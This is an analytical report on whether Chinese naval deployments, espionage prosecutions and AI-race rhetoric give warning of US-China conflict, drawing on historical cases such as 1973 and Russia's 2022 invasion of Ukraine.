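The aircraft count also gave hardly any warning of the autumn's naval deployment. Taiwan detected about 7.6 aircraft a day up to 19 August and about 7.5 a day from then until 3 November, if the two tallies are comparable. The count jumped only after the ships had arrived, when the ministry recorded 49 aircraft in 24 hours on 2 and 3 November, the highest daily figure of the year.

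### Was the November deployment one exercise?

The *Liaoning*, the oldest of China's three aircraft carriers, passed between the Japanese islands of Okinawa and Miyako on 14 October 2026. China's navy called the voyage "routine training" directed at no particular country. The carrier sailed through the South China Sea and around the southern Philippines, and was east of the Philippines by 28 October. That day Joseph Wu, the secretary-general of Taiwan's National Security Council, published a map showing more than 30 Chinese warships and almost 20 coastguard and other official ships across the region. On 3 November Wu put the number of ships at more than 100.

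A senior Taiwanese security official told Reuters that China had held a large, unannounced exercise in the Pacific that included simulated attacks on foreign forces and on cities, including Taiwan's. The official called it "silent intimidation" and compared China to a robber who lets the bank teller see the outline of a gun but gives nobody a reason to sound the alarm. By 13 November, about 70 vessels remained near the coast side of the island chain that runs from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines, according to Khaleej Times' *China stages unannounced Pacific drills in 'silent intimidation' of Taiwan, officials say* (2026).

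The Institute for the Study of War and the American Enterprise Institute, both American, also thought it was a single exercise. World Journal's *中國罕見3戰區水面兵力協同行動* (2026) summarises their report of 6 November. Four naval task groups from China's eastern, northern and southern commands were operating between Taiwan and the American island of Guam, while coastguard ships and other warships surrounded Taiwan at closer range. The institutes saw this as practice for cutting Taiwan off from outside help. Most big drills since 2022 had centred on the eastern command, so the mixture of fleets was unusual. They suggested that China left the exercise unannounced to make such deployments look normal and to give others less time to detect preparations for a real attack.

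CSIS disagreed. In *What China's Recent Military Surge Was—and Wasn't*, published on 23 November, Yang (2026) judged that the surge was probably several overlapping operations rather than one coordinated exercise. Some other evidence fits that view. The *Liaoning* had sailed three weeks before the peak with its own announcement, and Connell, of the Taiwan Security Monitor, recorded seven other Chinese warships passing south-western Japan between 16 and 18 October. A similar puzzle had arisen that summer, when China flew bombers and held naval drills with Russia, patrolled east of Taiwan and fired a missile from a submarine into the Pacific, all within about two weeks. Analysts interviewed for CNA's *'Extraordinary confluence'* (2026) warned that different services had planned these activities on different schedules, and that there was no public evidence of coordination.

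The case for a single exercise rests mostly on the ships' positions, which are fairly well documented but can't show whether one headquarters was directing them. The claim about simulated attacks on cities would be better evidence of a common plan, but it comes from an anonymous official whose government benefits from foreign sympathy. Yang's explanation seems slightly more likely to me, because autumn is a busy season for Chinese forces and separate voyages will sometimes coincide.

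This dispute matters less for forecasting war than the headlines suggested. If several operations overlapped, the count of 100 vessels was partly a coincidence of timing. If it was one exercise, China's fleets became better at working together, which makes a blockade more feasible in the coming years but does not mean that one was about to start. The previous December, China had sent more than 100 naval and coastguard vessels to sea during a quarrel with Japan, and no fighting followed. In November the fleet shrank before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and in a speech on 12 November Xi called for peaceful unification without mentioning force.

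### How practice can hide an attack

Frequent exercises weaken warning in three ways. Observers get used to them, so a level of activity that would have caused alarm in 2020 attracts little notice now. The defender cannot call up reservists for every exercise. And the attacker's forces are already closer to their wartime positions when the order to attack comes.

Egypt benefited from all three in 1973. Its forces repeatedly mobilised and trained near the Suez Canal that year. In May the activity looked so serious that Israel called up some reservists and strengthened its defences, at considerable expense, but Egypt did not attack. (Some historians think President Sadat had planned to attack and postponed it.) Eli Zeira, the head of Israeli military intelligence, had said war was unlikely, so the episode increased his credibility.

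Egypt began another exercise on 1 October. It also staged signs of calm, such as letting officers apply for leave to go on pilgrimage. Zeira's analysts attributed the troop movements to training and, on 5 October, still rated the chance of war as low. Egypt and Syria attacked the following afternoon. Israel had learned only that morning, from a source close to Egypt's leaders, that war would begin that day. Israeli plans were based on having at least 48 hours to call up the reserves.

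Zeira's judgment was disastrous, but it was not unreasonable based on the exercises alone. After so many mobilisations without a war, one more was weak evidence of an attack. Better evidence came on 4 and 5 October, when the Soviet Union hurriedly flew its advisers' families out of Egypt and Syria, which it would not have done for an exercise. Israeli intelligence noticed the evacuation but mistakenly gave it less weight than the long record of harmless exercises.

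Russia's two build-ups near Ukraine are a closer comparison, because satellites and journalists could observe them. In spring 2021 Russia assembled roughly 100,000 troops near the border and in Crimea and called it an exercise. On 22 April the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, announced the exercise was over, and many soldiers went home.

Russia began massing troops near Ukraine again in autumn 2021. By February 2022, the United States estimated that Russia had between 169,000 and 190,000 personnel in and around Ukraine, including Russian-backed separatists. Russia again said the troops were there for exercises, including one in Belarus that was due to end on 20 February. Russian troops stayed past that date, and Russia invaded on 24 February.

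Very large Russian forces exercised near Ukraine twice, and war followed only the second time, so the exercises alone were not a reliable warning. Other evidence distinguished the two cases better. The second force was considerably larger, and in December 2021 Russia published sweeping demands on NATO. In late January American officials said that Russia was moving blood supplies toward the border. Ukraine's deputy defence minister denied this at the time, which shows that even a very telling sign can be disputed until shortly before an attack.

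The false alarm of 2021 also made the later attack easier. Some units went home that April but left their heavy equipment near the border, so they had less to move in the autumn. Whether soldiers take their equipment home after an exercise is therefore worth checking.

### Preparations that are hard to hide

China would need much more than ships to invade Taiwan. In *How We Would Know When China Is Preparing to Invade Taiwan* (2022), John Culver, who had spent 35 years at the CIA, mostly on East Asian security, describes the steps China would probably take before a war with Taiwan and the United States. The table lists the main preparations.

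| Preparation | Claimed time before the attack |
|---|---|
| Factories sharply increase production of missiles and other munitions | At least a year |
| Leaders prepare the public for austerity and heavy casualties | More than a year, by implication |
| The armed forces stop discharging soldiers and officers | 6 to 12 months |
| Most regular training stops while crews overhaul equipment; submarines get new batteries | 3 to 6 months |
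| The government orders national mobilisation and commandeers ships, aircraft, trains and trucks | At least 3 or 4 months |
| The state tightens controls on capital, freezes foreign assets and brings its own money home | "Near-term"; no figure |
| The government stockpiles medicine, rations fuel and suspends key exports | No figure |
| Field hospitals open near ports, and the public gives blood | No figure |
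| Commanders cancel leave; military traffic disrupts civilian flights | No figure |

Culver concluded that China could not keep an invasion secret in the months before it. The argument is strong for physical preparations. An army that expects tens of thousands of casualties needs hospitals and blood, and it can't cross more than 100 kilometres of sea without ships. These preparations are also expensive, disruptive and difficult to reverse quietly, which makes them much better examples of a costly signal than another flight across the median line.

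Some items on the list are weaker signs of war than they seem, because they can also occur in disputes that stay well short of it. By Culver's own account, China stopped discharging soldiers in 2007, while it was pressuring Taiwan before an election, and no war followed. China's ban on mineral exports to the United States also ended in a truce.

The greater weakness is that Culver assumed Beijing would prepare for a long war. Russia did not prepare for one before it invaded Ukraine. Roughly 300 billion dollars of its central bank's reserves were still in places where Western governments could freeze them, and it did not order even a partial mobilisation until seven months after the invasion. Someone waiting for those two signs would have missed the largest invasion in Europe since 1945. Russia's leaders seem to have expected a quick victory, and a government that expects one has less reason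 to protect its money or disrupt its economy.

Culver answers that Russia's experience has probably made Beijing more careful, and that China would have to take American forces into account from the start. I find this fairly persuasive for the military preparations but less so for the financial ones, because leaders who misjudge how a war will go may also misjudge which preparations they need.

Others think China could assemble its invasion fleet much faster. Lyle Goldstein of Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, says in the group's *The red flags that will tell us when China's actually ready* (2024) that China's ports are full of suitable ships and that it could gather them "within days". This estimate covers only the ships, so it doesn't contradict Culver on munitions, hospitals or reservists. The two would disagree about whether Beijing might attack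 without finishing those other preparations.

*China Is Rehearsing More Than Amphibious Landings*, by Wang, Bernardo and colleagues, describes an August 2025 exercise in which Chinese forces practised landings on the south-eastern coast with civilian car ferries, landing craft that unload straight onto a beach, and a floating causeway. Specialised naval landing ships are scarce and conspicuous, but civilian vessels spread across many small commercial ports would be harder to tell apart from ordinary traffic. If China relies on them, observers may still detect a build-up, but later than Culver expected.

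National mobilisation remains the best single sign on the list. Culver writes that China had not ordered one since 1979, the year it invaded Vietnam. If there has been none since then, China has gone 47 years without a mobilisation or an invasion, which suggests that the yearly rate of mobilisation in peacetime is below about 6 percent. If a visible mobilisation would come before 80 percent of invasions, the likelihood ratio is at least 13, and seeing one should raise a 1 percent estimate of the chance of invasion within a year to 12 percent or more. A named drill would raise the same estimate to barely more than 1 percent.

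Mobilisation could lose its value as a warning sign through repetition, as it did in Egypt in 1973. Culver describes a leaked recording from April 2022 in which officials in Guangdong province rehearsed a mobilisation involving hundreds of thousands of people, almost 1,000 ships and 20 airports. Such rehearsals probably happen every year. If China started to hold them nationwide every year with real ships, outsiders would have to relearn how to tell a rehearsal from a real mobilisation.

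### A blockade could come with little notice

Culver was writing about invasion but noted that China has other options, such as seizing small islands off its coast, blockading Taiwan's ports, or imposing an economic quarantine (restricting trade without necessarily declaring a blockade). None of these requires landing a large army on Taiwan, so most of the preparations in the table would be unnecessary or much smaller.

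Justice Mission began less than an hour after China announced it, according to The Aviationist (2025). In August 2022, China announced its exercises more than a day in advance. This comparison shows how much notice Beijing chose to give, not how much warning an observer could have had, because the ships must have been at sea or ready to sail before the announcement. The November 2026 deployment is a better guide to how much warning is possible. The number of ships Wu reported rose from about 50 to more than 100 in six days, although the two counts may not cover quite the same waters.

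The coastguard has even less distance to travel. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) reported that its ships practised intercepting and detaining vessels during Justice Mission, and that 15 of them were operating around Taiwan and its outlying islands on the second day. From 1 June 2026, Chinese coastguard vessels patrolled east of Taiwan almost continuously for at least several weeks (Institute for the Study of War, 2026). If such a patrol were ordered to inspect ships bound for Taiwan, it would not need to change position, so the first inspection might be the first public sign of the order.

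The estimates below are therefore rough, and only the top row rests on a detailed published analysis.

| Use of force | Likely notice from visible preparations | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Invasion prepared for a long war | 3 to 12 months | Culver's list |
| Invasion that gambles on a quick collapse | Days to weeks | Goldstein's estimate for assembling ships; some preparations skipped |
| Naval blockade | Hours to about two weeks | Justice Mission; the growth of the fleet in November 2026 |
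| Coastguard quarantine | Possibly none | Patrols already in place |
| Missile strike or seizure of a small island | Hours to days | My guess, since the forces needed are small and already nearby |

A blockade might still have longer-term signs. If Beijing expected sanctions or a war with the United States to follow, it would have reason to stockpile fuel and food and move money home beforehand. But it might skip these steps, as Russia skipped some of its own, if it hoped that Taiwan would give in quickly or thought that a limited quarantine would not provoke a strong response.

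The ministry's daily totals will be little help in the last days before a blockade, so observers should look for behaviour that a drill cannot explain. China's exercises around Taiwan have had short, announced durations, and their closure zones have ended on time or nearly so. A zone that stayed closed after its end date would be a serious departure, as it was when the exercise in Belarus ran past its end date in February 2022. Instructions to insurers and shipping companies about which Taiwanese ports they could use, or Chinese coastguard crews boarding freighters, would be more serious still. By then the blockade would have started, and the task would be to stop it from turning into a wider war.

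## What do espionage prosecutions reveal?

Espionage trials are a less timely indicator than warship movements because they usually concern events from years earlier. The number of trials also depends on how hard the police look, which cases prosecutors bring, and how much publicity officials want. A rise in prosecutions may mean that spying increased some years ago, or only that the authorities became more interested in it.

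### From theft to verdict

Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, copied more than 1,000 confidential files about Google's AI supercomputers, and his prosecution shows how long such cases can take. Most of the dates below come from NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*.

| Stage | Date | Full months since the first upload |
|---|---|---|
| Ding starts copying files to a personal account | May 2022 | 0 |
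| Google discovers the copying | December 2023 | 19 |
| Prosecutors charge Ding | March 2024 | 21 |
| A jury convicts him on 14 counts | January 2026 | 44 |
| The judge throws out seven of the counts | August 2026 | 50 |
| The judge sentences him to a day less than a year in prison | September 2026 | 51 |

Google discovered Ding's theft only after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of his own AI company. If he had been more discreet, the case might have started much later or not at all.

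Seven of the 14 counts were for stealing trade secrets and seven were for economic espionage, which means stealing them to benefit a foreign government. An FBI official called the verdict the "first-ever conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges", according to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026). The judge later overturned all seven espionage counts because he found too little evidence that Ding, when he copied the files, knew or intended that this would benefit the Chinese government (Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*). A count of AI espionage convictions would therefore have dropped from one in January to zero in September, although the theft itself had not changed.

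The State Department nevertheless imposed sanctions on Ding's business network in October, while he was appealing his remaining convictions, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Trump and Xi met in September and again in November.

Many spies never reach a courtroom. Those who work from embassies usually have diplomatic immunity, so the host government can only expel them. Counter-intelligence officers may leave a known spy in place to see whom he meets, and prosecutors may drop a case to avoid revealing secret evidence.

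### A count that moved with policy

In November 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese theft of trade secrets, hacking and covert influence. By December 2021, MIT Technology Review had counted 77 cases against more than 150 defendants, about a quarter of whom had pleaded guilty or been found guilty. Cases about "research integrity", which usually meant that a scientist had hidden Chinese funding or a Chinese post, rose from none of those announced in 2018 to 16 of the 31 new cases in 2020. American professors had held such posts for years, so the increase mostly shows that prosecutors had started to pursue non-disclosure as a crime.

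The result is different when cases are counted by a fixed legal definition. The lawyer Andrew Kim studied cases under the Economic Espionage Act, the main federal law against stealing trade secrets. He found 105 during the Obama administration and 52 between 2016 and 2020, MIT Technology Review reported. That is about 13 a year over Obama's eight years and 10 to 13 a year afterwards, depending on whether the later period covers five years or four. The government's best-known campaign against Chinese spying therefore brought no visible increase in cases under the law that most directly covers it. Only 3 percent of the cases in Kim's study involved university workers, despite the attention to campuses.

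The Justice Department dropped the China Initiative in February 2022, after losing prominent cases against scientists (Roll Call's *Justice Department expands effort to tackle tech enabled threats* (2022)). Matthew Olsen, the official in charge, said critics had come to see it as unfair to people of Chinese origin. The department's review found no biased charging decisions, and Olsen promised to keep prosecuting the same kinds of threat, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Ends Trump-Era China Initiative* (2022). New cases under that name stopped in the same year that Washington began its chip controls and China fired missiles over Taiwan, so anyone measuring tension by the initiative's caseload would have wrongly concluded that relations were improving.

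American prosecutors have pursued at least one China-related spying case every year from 2022 to 2026. These cases are as regular as major export controls, so the same limit applies to them. One more prosecution should raise a 5 percent estimate of a slide toward great-power war to no more than about 9 percent.

### Smuggled chips and copied models

Prosecutors also bring cases over AI chips, usually under export-control and smuggling laws. Four stand out from 2025 and early 2026:

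- In August 2025 they charged two Chinese nationals in California with shipping chips worth tens of millions of dollars to China, partly through Singapore and Malaysia.
- In November 2025 they charged four people in Florida over a scheme that allegedly sent about 400 Nvidia A100 chips to China.
- In December 2025 they announced a Texas investigation into at least 160 million dollars' worth of H100 and H200 chips. One businessman and his company had already pleaded guilty.
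- In March 2026 they charged a co-founder of Super Micro, an American server manufacturer, and two other men. The case concerns servers worth about 2.5 billion dollars sold to a company in South-East Asia, many of which allegedly went on to China.

The sums grew quickly, but perhaps only because investigators had reached larger suppliers. The number of cases also depends on what the law forbids. The Justice Department announced the Texas case on 8 December 2025, the same day Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 to China. If Washington lifted its chip controls, smuggling cases would eventually disappear, whatever either government was planning.

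Some copying, such as distillation, may never lead to a trial. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. In February 2026 the American company Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to Congress that month, and in April the White House's science adviser accused Chinese entities of distillation on an industrial scale.

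These claims come from competitors and a rival government, and outsiders can't check the companies' logs. Distillation is also common within the industry, and it isn't clear that it is a crime, even when it breaks a company's terms of service. Distillation could still matter more to the balance between the two countries than Ding's files. If Chinese firms can copy American models cheaply, Beijing has less reason to fear falling permanently behind, and that fear was the most plausible way for chip controls to lead to war. But Washington might respond by trying harder to cut China off.

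### The allegation at Nvidia

On 29 October 2026 the New York Times reported on ties between Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. (They are not related.) According to the report, American officials had concluded that she was passing information to Beijing. Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026) describes what followed. Jensen Huang admitted on 8 November that he had been unfaithful to his wife, and he resigned on 12 November.

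The spying claim remains an allegation that no court has tested. China's foreign ministry called it a smear (Associated Press, *China dismisses as a smear campaign claims of a spy plot*, 2026). CNN reported that American officials disagreed about the evidence that Chinese intelligence had recruited her. The attorney general said investigators had reached no conclusion (MeriTalk, *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*). Singapore has investigated her and Megaspeed over possible false declarations about servers, but its government says that inquiry is unrelated to espionage.

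Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang on 23 November. Trump had called for his return and said the government had no evidence that Huang had broken the law (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*).

The affair changed policy more than diplomacy. It influenced when Washington issued its November chip rule. On the day Huang returned, the Commerce Department also put Megaspeed and six other firms in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on its Entity List, and it will usually refuse licences to supply them. One of the firms belongs to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, which called the listing "erroneous", according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors have not charged it.

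Most of the grounds for suspecting Megaspeed were old. As MeriTalk recounts, the Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, and in June 2025 its agents inspected the company and Nvidia stopped selling to it. Megaspeed was blacklisted 17 months later. Treasury Secretary Bessent said his department had wanted the blacklisting for months, so the publicity probably contributed more to it than any new discovery. The Shenzhen summit still went ahead a week after Huang's resignation.

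Observer compares the affair to a 1987 scandal over high-tech equipment that a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba had sold to the Soviet Union. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned that July. Five months later, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty on medium-range missiles.

### Detentions and exit bans in China

China's revised counter-espionage law, which took effect on 1 July 2023, extended the definition of espionage beyond state secrets and intelligence to other documents, data and materials related to "national security and interests". The law doesn't define those interests, so state security officers have wide discretion. They had already become more active that spring, when Chinese authorities detained five employees of the Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for clients, and questioned staff at the consultancy Bain. Courts usually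 hear spying cases in secret, and the Ministry of State Security chooses which ones to publicise, so outsiders can't count them reliably.

The US government considers two Americans in China wrongfully detained. Youlin Chen is a seismologist whose American-funded research dealt with detecting North Korean nuclear tests. Chinese agents arrested him at Beijing's airport on 5 November 2024, and prosecutors charged him with espionage the following May (The Straits Times' *Lawmakers urge Trump to press Xi on detained Americans, political prisoners*). Agents detained Min Zin, who studies Myanmar, on 3 June 2026, after he travelled to Kunming for an academic conference at a Chinese professor's invitation (CBS News' *Trump expected to raise cases of Americans detained in China*). He had not been formally charged by the Shenzhen summit. Chen's family denies the charge, and Min Zin's wife says the accusations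 against her husband are false. China says its judicial authorities are following the law.

The dates of these cases don't follow the ups and downs of US-China relations. Chen's arrest came 11 days before Biden and Xi met in Lima, and on 27 November 2024 China freed three other Americans in a prisoner exchange. The Chinese prisoners sent home included Xu Yanjun, an intelligence officer serving 20 years for trying to steal aviation secrets. Min Zin's detention came three weeks after Trump's state visit to Beijing. In July 2026 China released Ezra Jin, a pastor whose freedom American lawmakers had sought.

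Beijing has been unusually unresponsive about Chen and Min Zin. Trump raised Chen's case with Xi in May and both cases in September, and an aide raised them again in Shenzhen. Washington is now considering naming China a "State Sponsor of Wrongful Detention", which could lead to financial sanctions and visa restrictions, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump says aide raised cases of two Americans detained in China*. A release around the G20 meeting in December would be mildly encouraging, but China could free both men without giving up much or changing any of its military plans.

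China also uses exit bans, which stop people from leaving the country without jailing them. The American academics Chris Carr and Jack Wroldsen found 128 foreigners under such bans between 1995 and 2019, 29 of them American. Many were caught up in commercial disputes. In July 2025 it emerged that China had barred a Wells Fargo banker and a US Commerce Department employee from leaving. Bans also affect Chinese AI specialists. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that China had barred two founders of Manus, an AI company that Meta was buying, from leaving while officials reviewed the sale. That suggests Beijing regards its AI talent as a strategic asset, which is some evidence about the rivalry over AI but very little evidence about the risk of war.

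### 105 Soviet officials

On 24 September 1971 Britain expelled 90 Soviet officials for spying and barred another 15, who were abroad, from returning. Foreign Secretary Alec Douglas-Home had complained privately to his Soviet counterpart without success. Oleg Lyalin, a KGB officer, had then defected and described plans for sabotage in Britain if war broke out. Moscow responded to the expulsions by expelling or barring 18 Britons.

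Three weeks before the expulsions, Britain, France, the United States and the Soviet Union had signed an agreement on Berlin, the most dangerous place in Europe. The following May, Washington and Moscow agreed to limit their nuclear weapons. Relations between Britain and the Soviet Union were cool for about two years, until Douglas-Home visited Moscow in December 1973. Lyalin's information was apparently accurate, but the Soviet sabotage plans were for a war that Moscow was not about to start. Someone who knew only about those plans and the expulsions might have wrongly expected a dangerous winter.

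Later cases fit the same pattern. In autumn 1986 the United States expelled 80 Soviet officials, before and after the Reykjavik summit, and the two countries signed the missile treaty a year later. In 2018 more than 20 countries expelled over 150 Russian officials after the poisoning of a former Russian spy in England. Russia invaded Ukraine four years later, but it has not gone to war with any of the larger countries that took part. In July 2020 Washington closed China's consulate in Houston, calling it a centre of spying, and Beijing closed the American consulate in Chengdu.

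### Arrests that did come before war

In the six months before it went to war with Germany, the United States expelled and arrested German agents. On 16 June 1941 the State Department ordered Germany to close its American consulates, and at the end of that month the FBI broke up a German spy ring of 33 people. Germany declared war on 11 December. A jury convicted the last 14 members of the ring two days later, so those convictions could not have served as a warning of war.

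The arrests would have been a correct warning of war, but better evidence was available by then. The United States was already arming Britain, and in September 1941 Roosevelt announced that the navy would attack German submarines that threatened shipping. Germany declared war when it did because Japan had attacked Pearl Harbor.

In June 1941 the FBI arrested Itaru Tachibana, a Japanese naval officer, for spying in Los Angeles. The Japanese ambassador asked for leniency, and the State Department, which wanted to protect its talks with Tokyo, let Tachibana go home without a trial. A government that hopes to avoid war may hold back from prosecuting spies, so fewer prosecutions can accompany growing danger.

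Espionage cases between Britain and Germany before 1914 were equally confusing signs. Germany imprisoned two British officers in 1910 for spying on its coastal defences, and the Kaiser pardoned them in May 1913, 15 months before the two countries went to war. British counter-intelligence watched suspected German agents for years and arrested many of them only when the war began, so that wave of arrests gave no warning of it. Historians dispute how many of the suspects were really spies.

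### Signs that would be harder to explain away

Spies' targets can be more informative than the number of spies caught. In September 1941 Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to report the positions of American warships in Pearl Harbor by area. American codebreakers read the message in October, but their superiors did not recognise it as preparation for an attack. The equivalent for AI would be agents mapping data centres' power and cooling systems instead of copying chip designs. Even that would not prove that a government planned to attack, because governments prepare for wars they don't intend to start. American agencies said in February 2024 that Chinese hackers known as Volt Typhoon had kept access to some American infrastructure for at least five years, apparently to be able to disrupt it in a crisis.

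A few reciprocal arrests are compatible with managed rivalry. Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, a senior executive of the Chinese company Huawei, at American request in December 2018, and nine days later China detained two Canadians. All three went home on the same day in September 2021. It would be more worrying if two rival governments each detained dozens of the other's AI engineers within a few weeks, refused consular visits and named no terms for their release, because the arrests would then be much less likely to be a bargaining tactic.

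An end to prisoner exchanges would be weak evidence of a slide toward war, because long gaps between exchanges are normal. Continued exchanges aren't very reassuring either, since the United States and Russia carried out a large one in August 2024, during the war in Ukraine.

A government's decision to bring its own people home is probably the best sign in this group. Withdrawing researchers, business people and embassy families disrupts a country's own work more than expelling foreigners does, and it may reveal the country's plans. The Soviet Union flew families out of Egypt and Syria two days before the 1973 war, and the United States ordered embassy families out of Kyiv a month before Russia's invasion. As a rough guess, a sudden withdrawal might be 3 to 15 times as likely in a slide as in a managed rivalry, which would raise a 5 percent estimate to between 14 and 44 percent. Observers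 would first have to rule out other reasons, such as Covid, which led the United States to order most of its consular staff to leave Shanghai in April 2022.

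## Does calling AI a matter of national survival predict conflict?

On 23 July 2025 President Trump promised technology executives and investors in Washington that "America is going to win" the AI race. When he met Xi in Shenzhen sixteen months later, he welcomed cooperation on AI, according to Beijing. Neither remark helps much in judging whether the two countries will fight. Politicians and journalists have described AI in terms of races and cold wars since at least 2018, so more such talk should hardly change an estimate of the risk of war. Some official warnings have been much better evidence, but they were more specific than talk of winning or losing.

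### Importance, race and survival

People who call AI vital to the nation may be making any of three claims:

- Importance: AI will matter a great deal to the economy and the armed forces.
- Race: the country must develop AI faster than its rival.
- Survival: losing would end the nation's independence or way of life.

Unlike calling AI important or calling it a race, calling it a matter of national survival implies that war might be better than losing. A government that thinks AI is important can buy it from abroad, and one that loses a race can carry on, as the Soviet Union did after Americans landed on the Moon in 1969. The statements below show how these claims differ and what each speaker stood to gain.

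| Speaker | Audience | Words | Claim | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping, April 2025 | The Politburo | AI is a "strategic technology" | Importance | Directing officials and money toward self-reliance |
| Li Qiang, China's premier, July 2025 | An AI conference in Shanghai | AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies | Importance | Winning over countries that lack their own chips |
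| Trump, July 2025 | Executives and investors | "America is going to win" | Race | Promoting a plan to cut regulation and build data centres faster |
| OpenAI, March 2025 | The White House science office | Without free use of copyrighted material, the race is "effectively over" | Race | A legal right to train on that material |
| Jensen Huang of Nvidia, November 2025 | The Financial Times | "China is going to win the AI race" | Race | Selling more chips with fewer restrictions |
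| Vice President Vance, May 2025 | A New York Times podcast | If only America paused, people might be "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." | Survival | Arguing against a pause |
| Dario Amodei of Anthropic, January 2026 | The Davos forum | Selling advanced chips to China is like "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" | Close to survival | Keeping chips from rival developers |

Huang revised his prediction within a few hours. In a statement Nvidia published in his name, he said China was "nanoseconds behind America" and called an American victory vital. He still wanted the same policy, which was to let Nvidia sell to more of the world's developers.

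A speaker with an interest in a claim may still be sincere. Amodei competes with Chinese companies, but he may also believe that advanced AI controlled by an authoritarian government would be as dangerous as he suggests. Observers will find this hard to judge, because sincere speakers and merely self-interested ones would use much the same words.

Neither president in the table called AI a matter of national survival. Seven quotations are too few to show how common that claim is, but Beijing seems to reserve its gravest language for Taiwan, which it calls the core of its core interests.

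### How a threat justifies exceptional measures

Securitization is the act of presenting an issue as a threat to survival to justify exceptional measures. The Danish scholar Ole Wæver and his colleagues developed the idea in the 1990s. A speaker names something that must survive, such as the nation, says what threatens it, and argues that normal rules are too slow or too weak for the danger. The attempt succeeds only if the audience, usually legislators, officials or voters, accepts this argument and allows the measures.

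*Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, by He and Heeks, applies the idea to AI. It distinguishes the terms "AI race" and "AI competition" from "AI arms race" and "AI cold war", which present the other country as a threat serious enough to require exceptional measures. The study is the closest thing to a recent text study of AI race language. He and Heeks searched Google Scholar and Web of Science for "AI cold war", checked the results for relevance, and qualitatively reviewed the arguments in 62 academic publications dated up to 2024 and in selected policy documents. They did not measure how often leaders used such language or whether hostile acts followed it, and no published study appears to have done so.

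The reviewed literature gives some respectable reasons for treating AI as a security issue. Most AI has both civilian and military uses, it spreads more easily than missiles do, and the American and Chinese governments are investing heavily in its military applications. Critics reply that the threat from China has often been exaggerated, as American officials once exaggerated the number of Soviet bombers and missiles. The Quincy Institute's *Threat Inflation and the Chinese Military* similarly criticizes the "grossly hyperbolic language" in many American assessments of China's armed forces.

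Exceptional measures can be aimed at domestic targets rather than the rival. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that described America as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge AI laws passed by American states such as California. Some scholars cited by He and Heeks suspect that some talk of an AI cold war is an attempt to head off regulation.

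### Does this language trap the leaders who use it?

A leader who says that the nation's survival depends on winning may find it hard to settle for less, much as if they had made a public promise. Opponents can describe any compromise as surrender, and agencies and companies funded for the race will lobby to continue it. The claim could also narrow the other government's choices if its planners prepare for the most threatening interpretation.

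A speech meant as harmless campaigning could still frighten a rival, and the events of 1914 offer some evidence for this. Winter (2003), in *Asymmetrical Perceptions of Power in Crises*, examined British and German newspapers and diplomatic documents for "power imagery", or references to force, control and influence. People on each side exaggerated such language when reporting the other side's statements and toned it down when reporting their own. The gap grew as the crisis went on, which made each side seem more threatening to the other. American and Soviet newspapers did not show the same pattern during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

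Trump's record is evidence that race language does not bind the person who uses it. Less than five months after promising to win the AI race, he agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 chip to China. Mint reported that after his talks with Xi in September 2026, Trump posted that Xi "seemed to like" the name "SUPER INTELLIGENCE". According to the Chinese account described by Outlook India, Trump argued in Shenzhen that two powerful countries should work together for global stability.

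Trump spoke of victory to Americans and of friendship to Xi. The contradiction did him little visible harm, so his talk of an AI race does not seem to have committed him to anything. But he changes his position more freely than most politicians, and a president who depended on a party united against China might find it harder to back down. The November chip rule shows that friendly words are not binding either.

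Talk of an AI race has been too constant to be a useful warning of conflict. He and Heeks trace the phrase "AI cold war" to an October 2018 Wired article, whose authors thought talk of an AI arms race was already pervasive in the American media. The Brookings Institution's *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence*, written during Trump's first term, described "near-daily invocations of the Cold War" and argued that the arms-race comparison hid more than it clarified.

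If such language appeared every year from 2018 to 2026, and those were years of managed rivalry, its observed likelihood ratio (how likely it is to appear during a slide toward war, divided by how likely it is during managed rivalry) is at most 1. With only nine years of data, the true ratio could be as high as about 1.4, which would raise a 5 percent estimate of a slide to 7 percent. Explicit claims that AI is a matter of national survival are probably rarer and might deserve somewhat more weight, but nobody has counted them.

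### Do leaders' arguments become simpler before a war?

Some psychologists look for signs of war in how leaders argue. They score passages from 1 to 7 for integrative complexity, which is how far a passage recognises different points of view and connects them. In *Assessing integrative complexity at a distance* (Suedfeld, Guttieri and Tetlock, 2003), a passage scores 1 if it allows only one legitimate view and 3 if it recognises two. Higher scores require some connection between the views, such as a trade-off. "We must beat China in AI" would score 1. "Chip controls slow China down, but they also cost our companies sales" would probably score 3. A speech that weighed those two effects and proposed a compromise would score higher.

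Suedfeld and Tetlock (1977), in *Integrative Complexity of Communications in International Crises*, scored diplomatic messages from five crises. The crises of 1914 and 1950 led to war, and the crises of 1911, 1948 and 1962 ended peacefully. The messages were significantly simpler in the crises that led to war. Complexity fell as the 1914 crisis approached its climax and before the Korean War in 1950. It rose in 1962 and held steady or rose in the other two peaceful crises.

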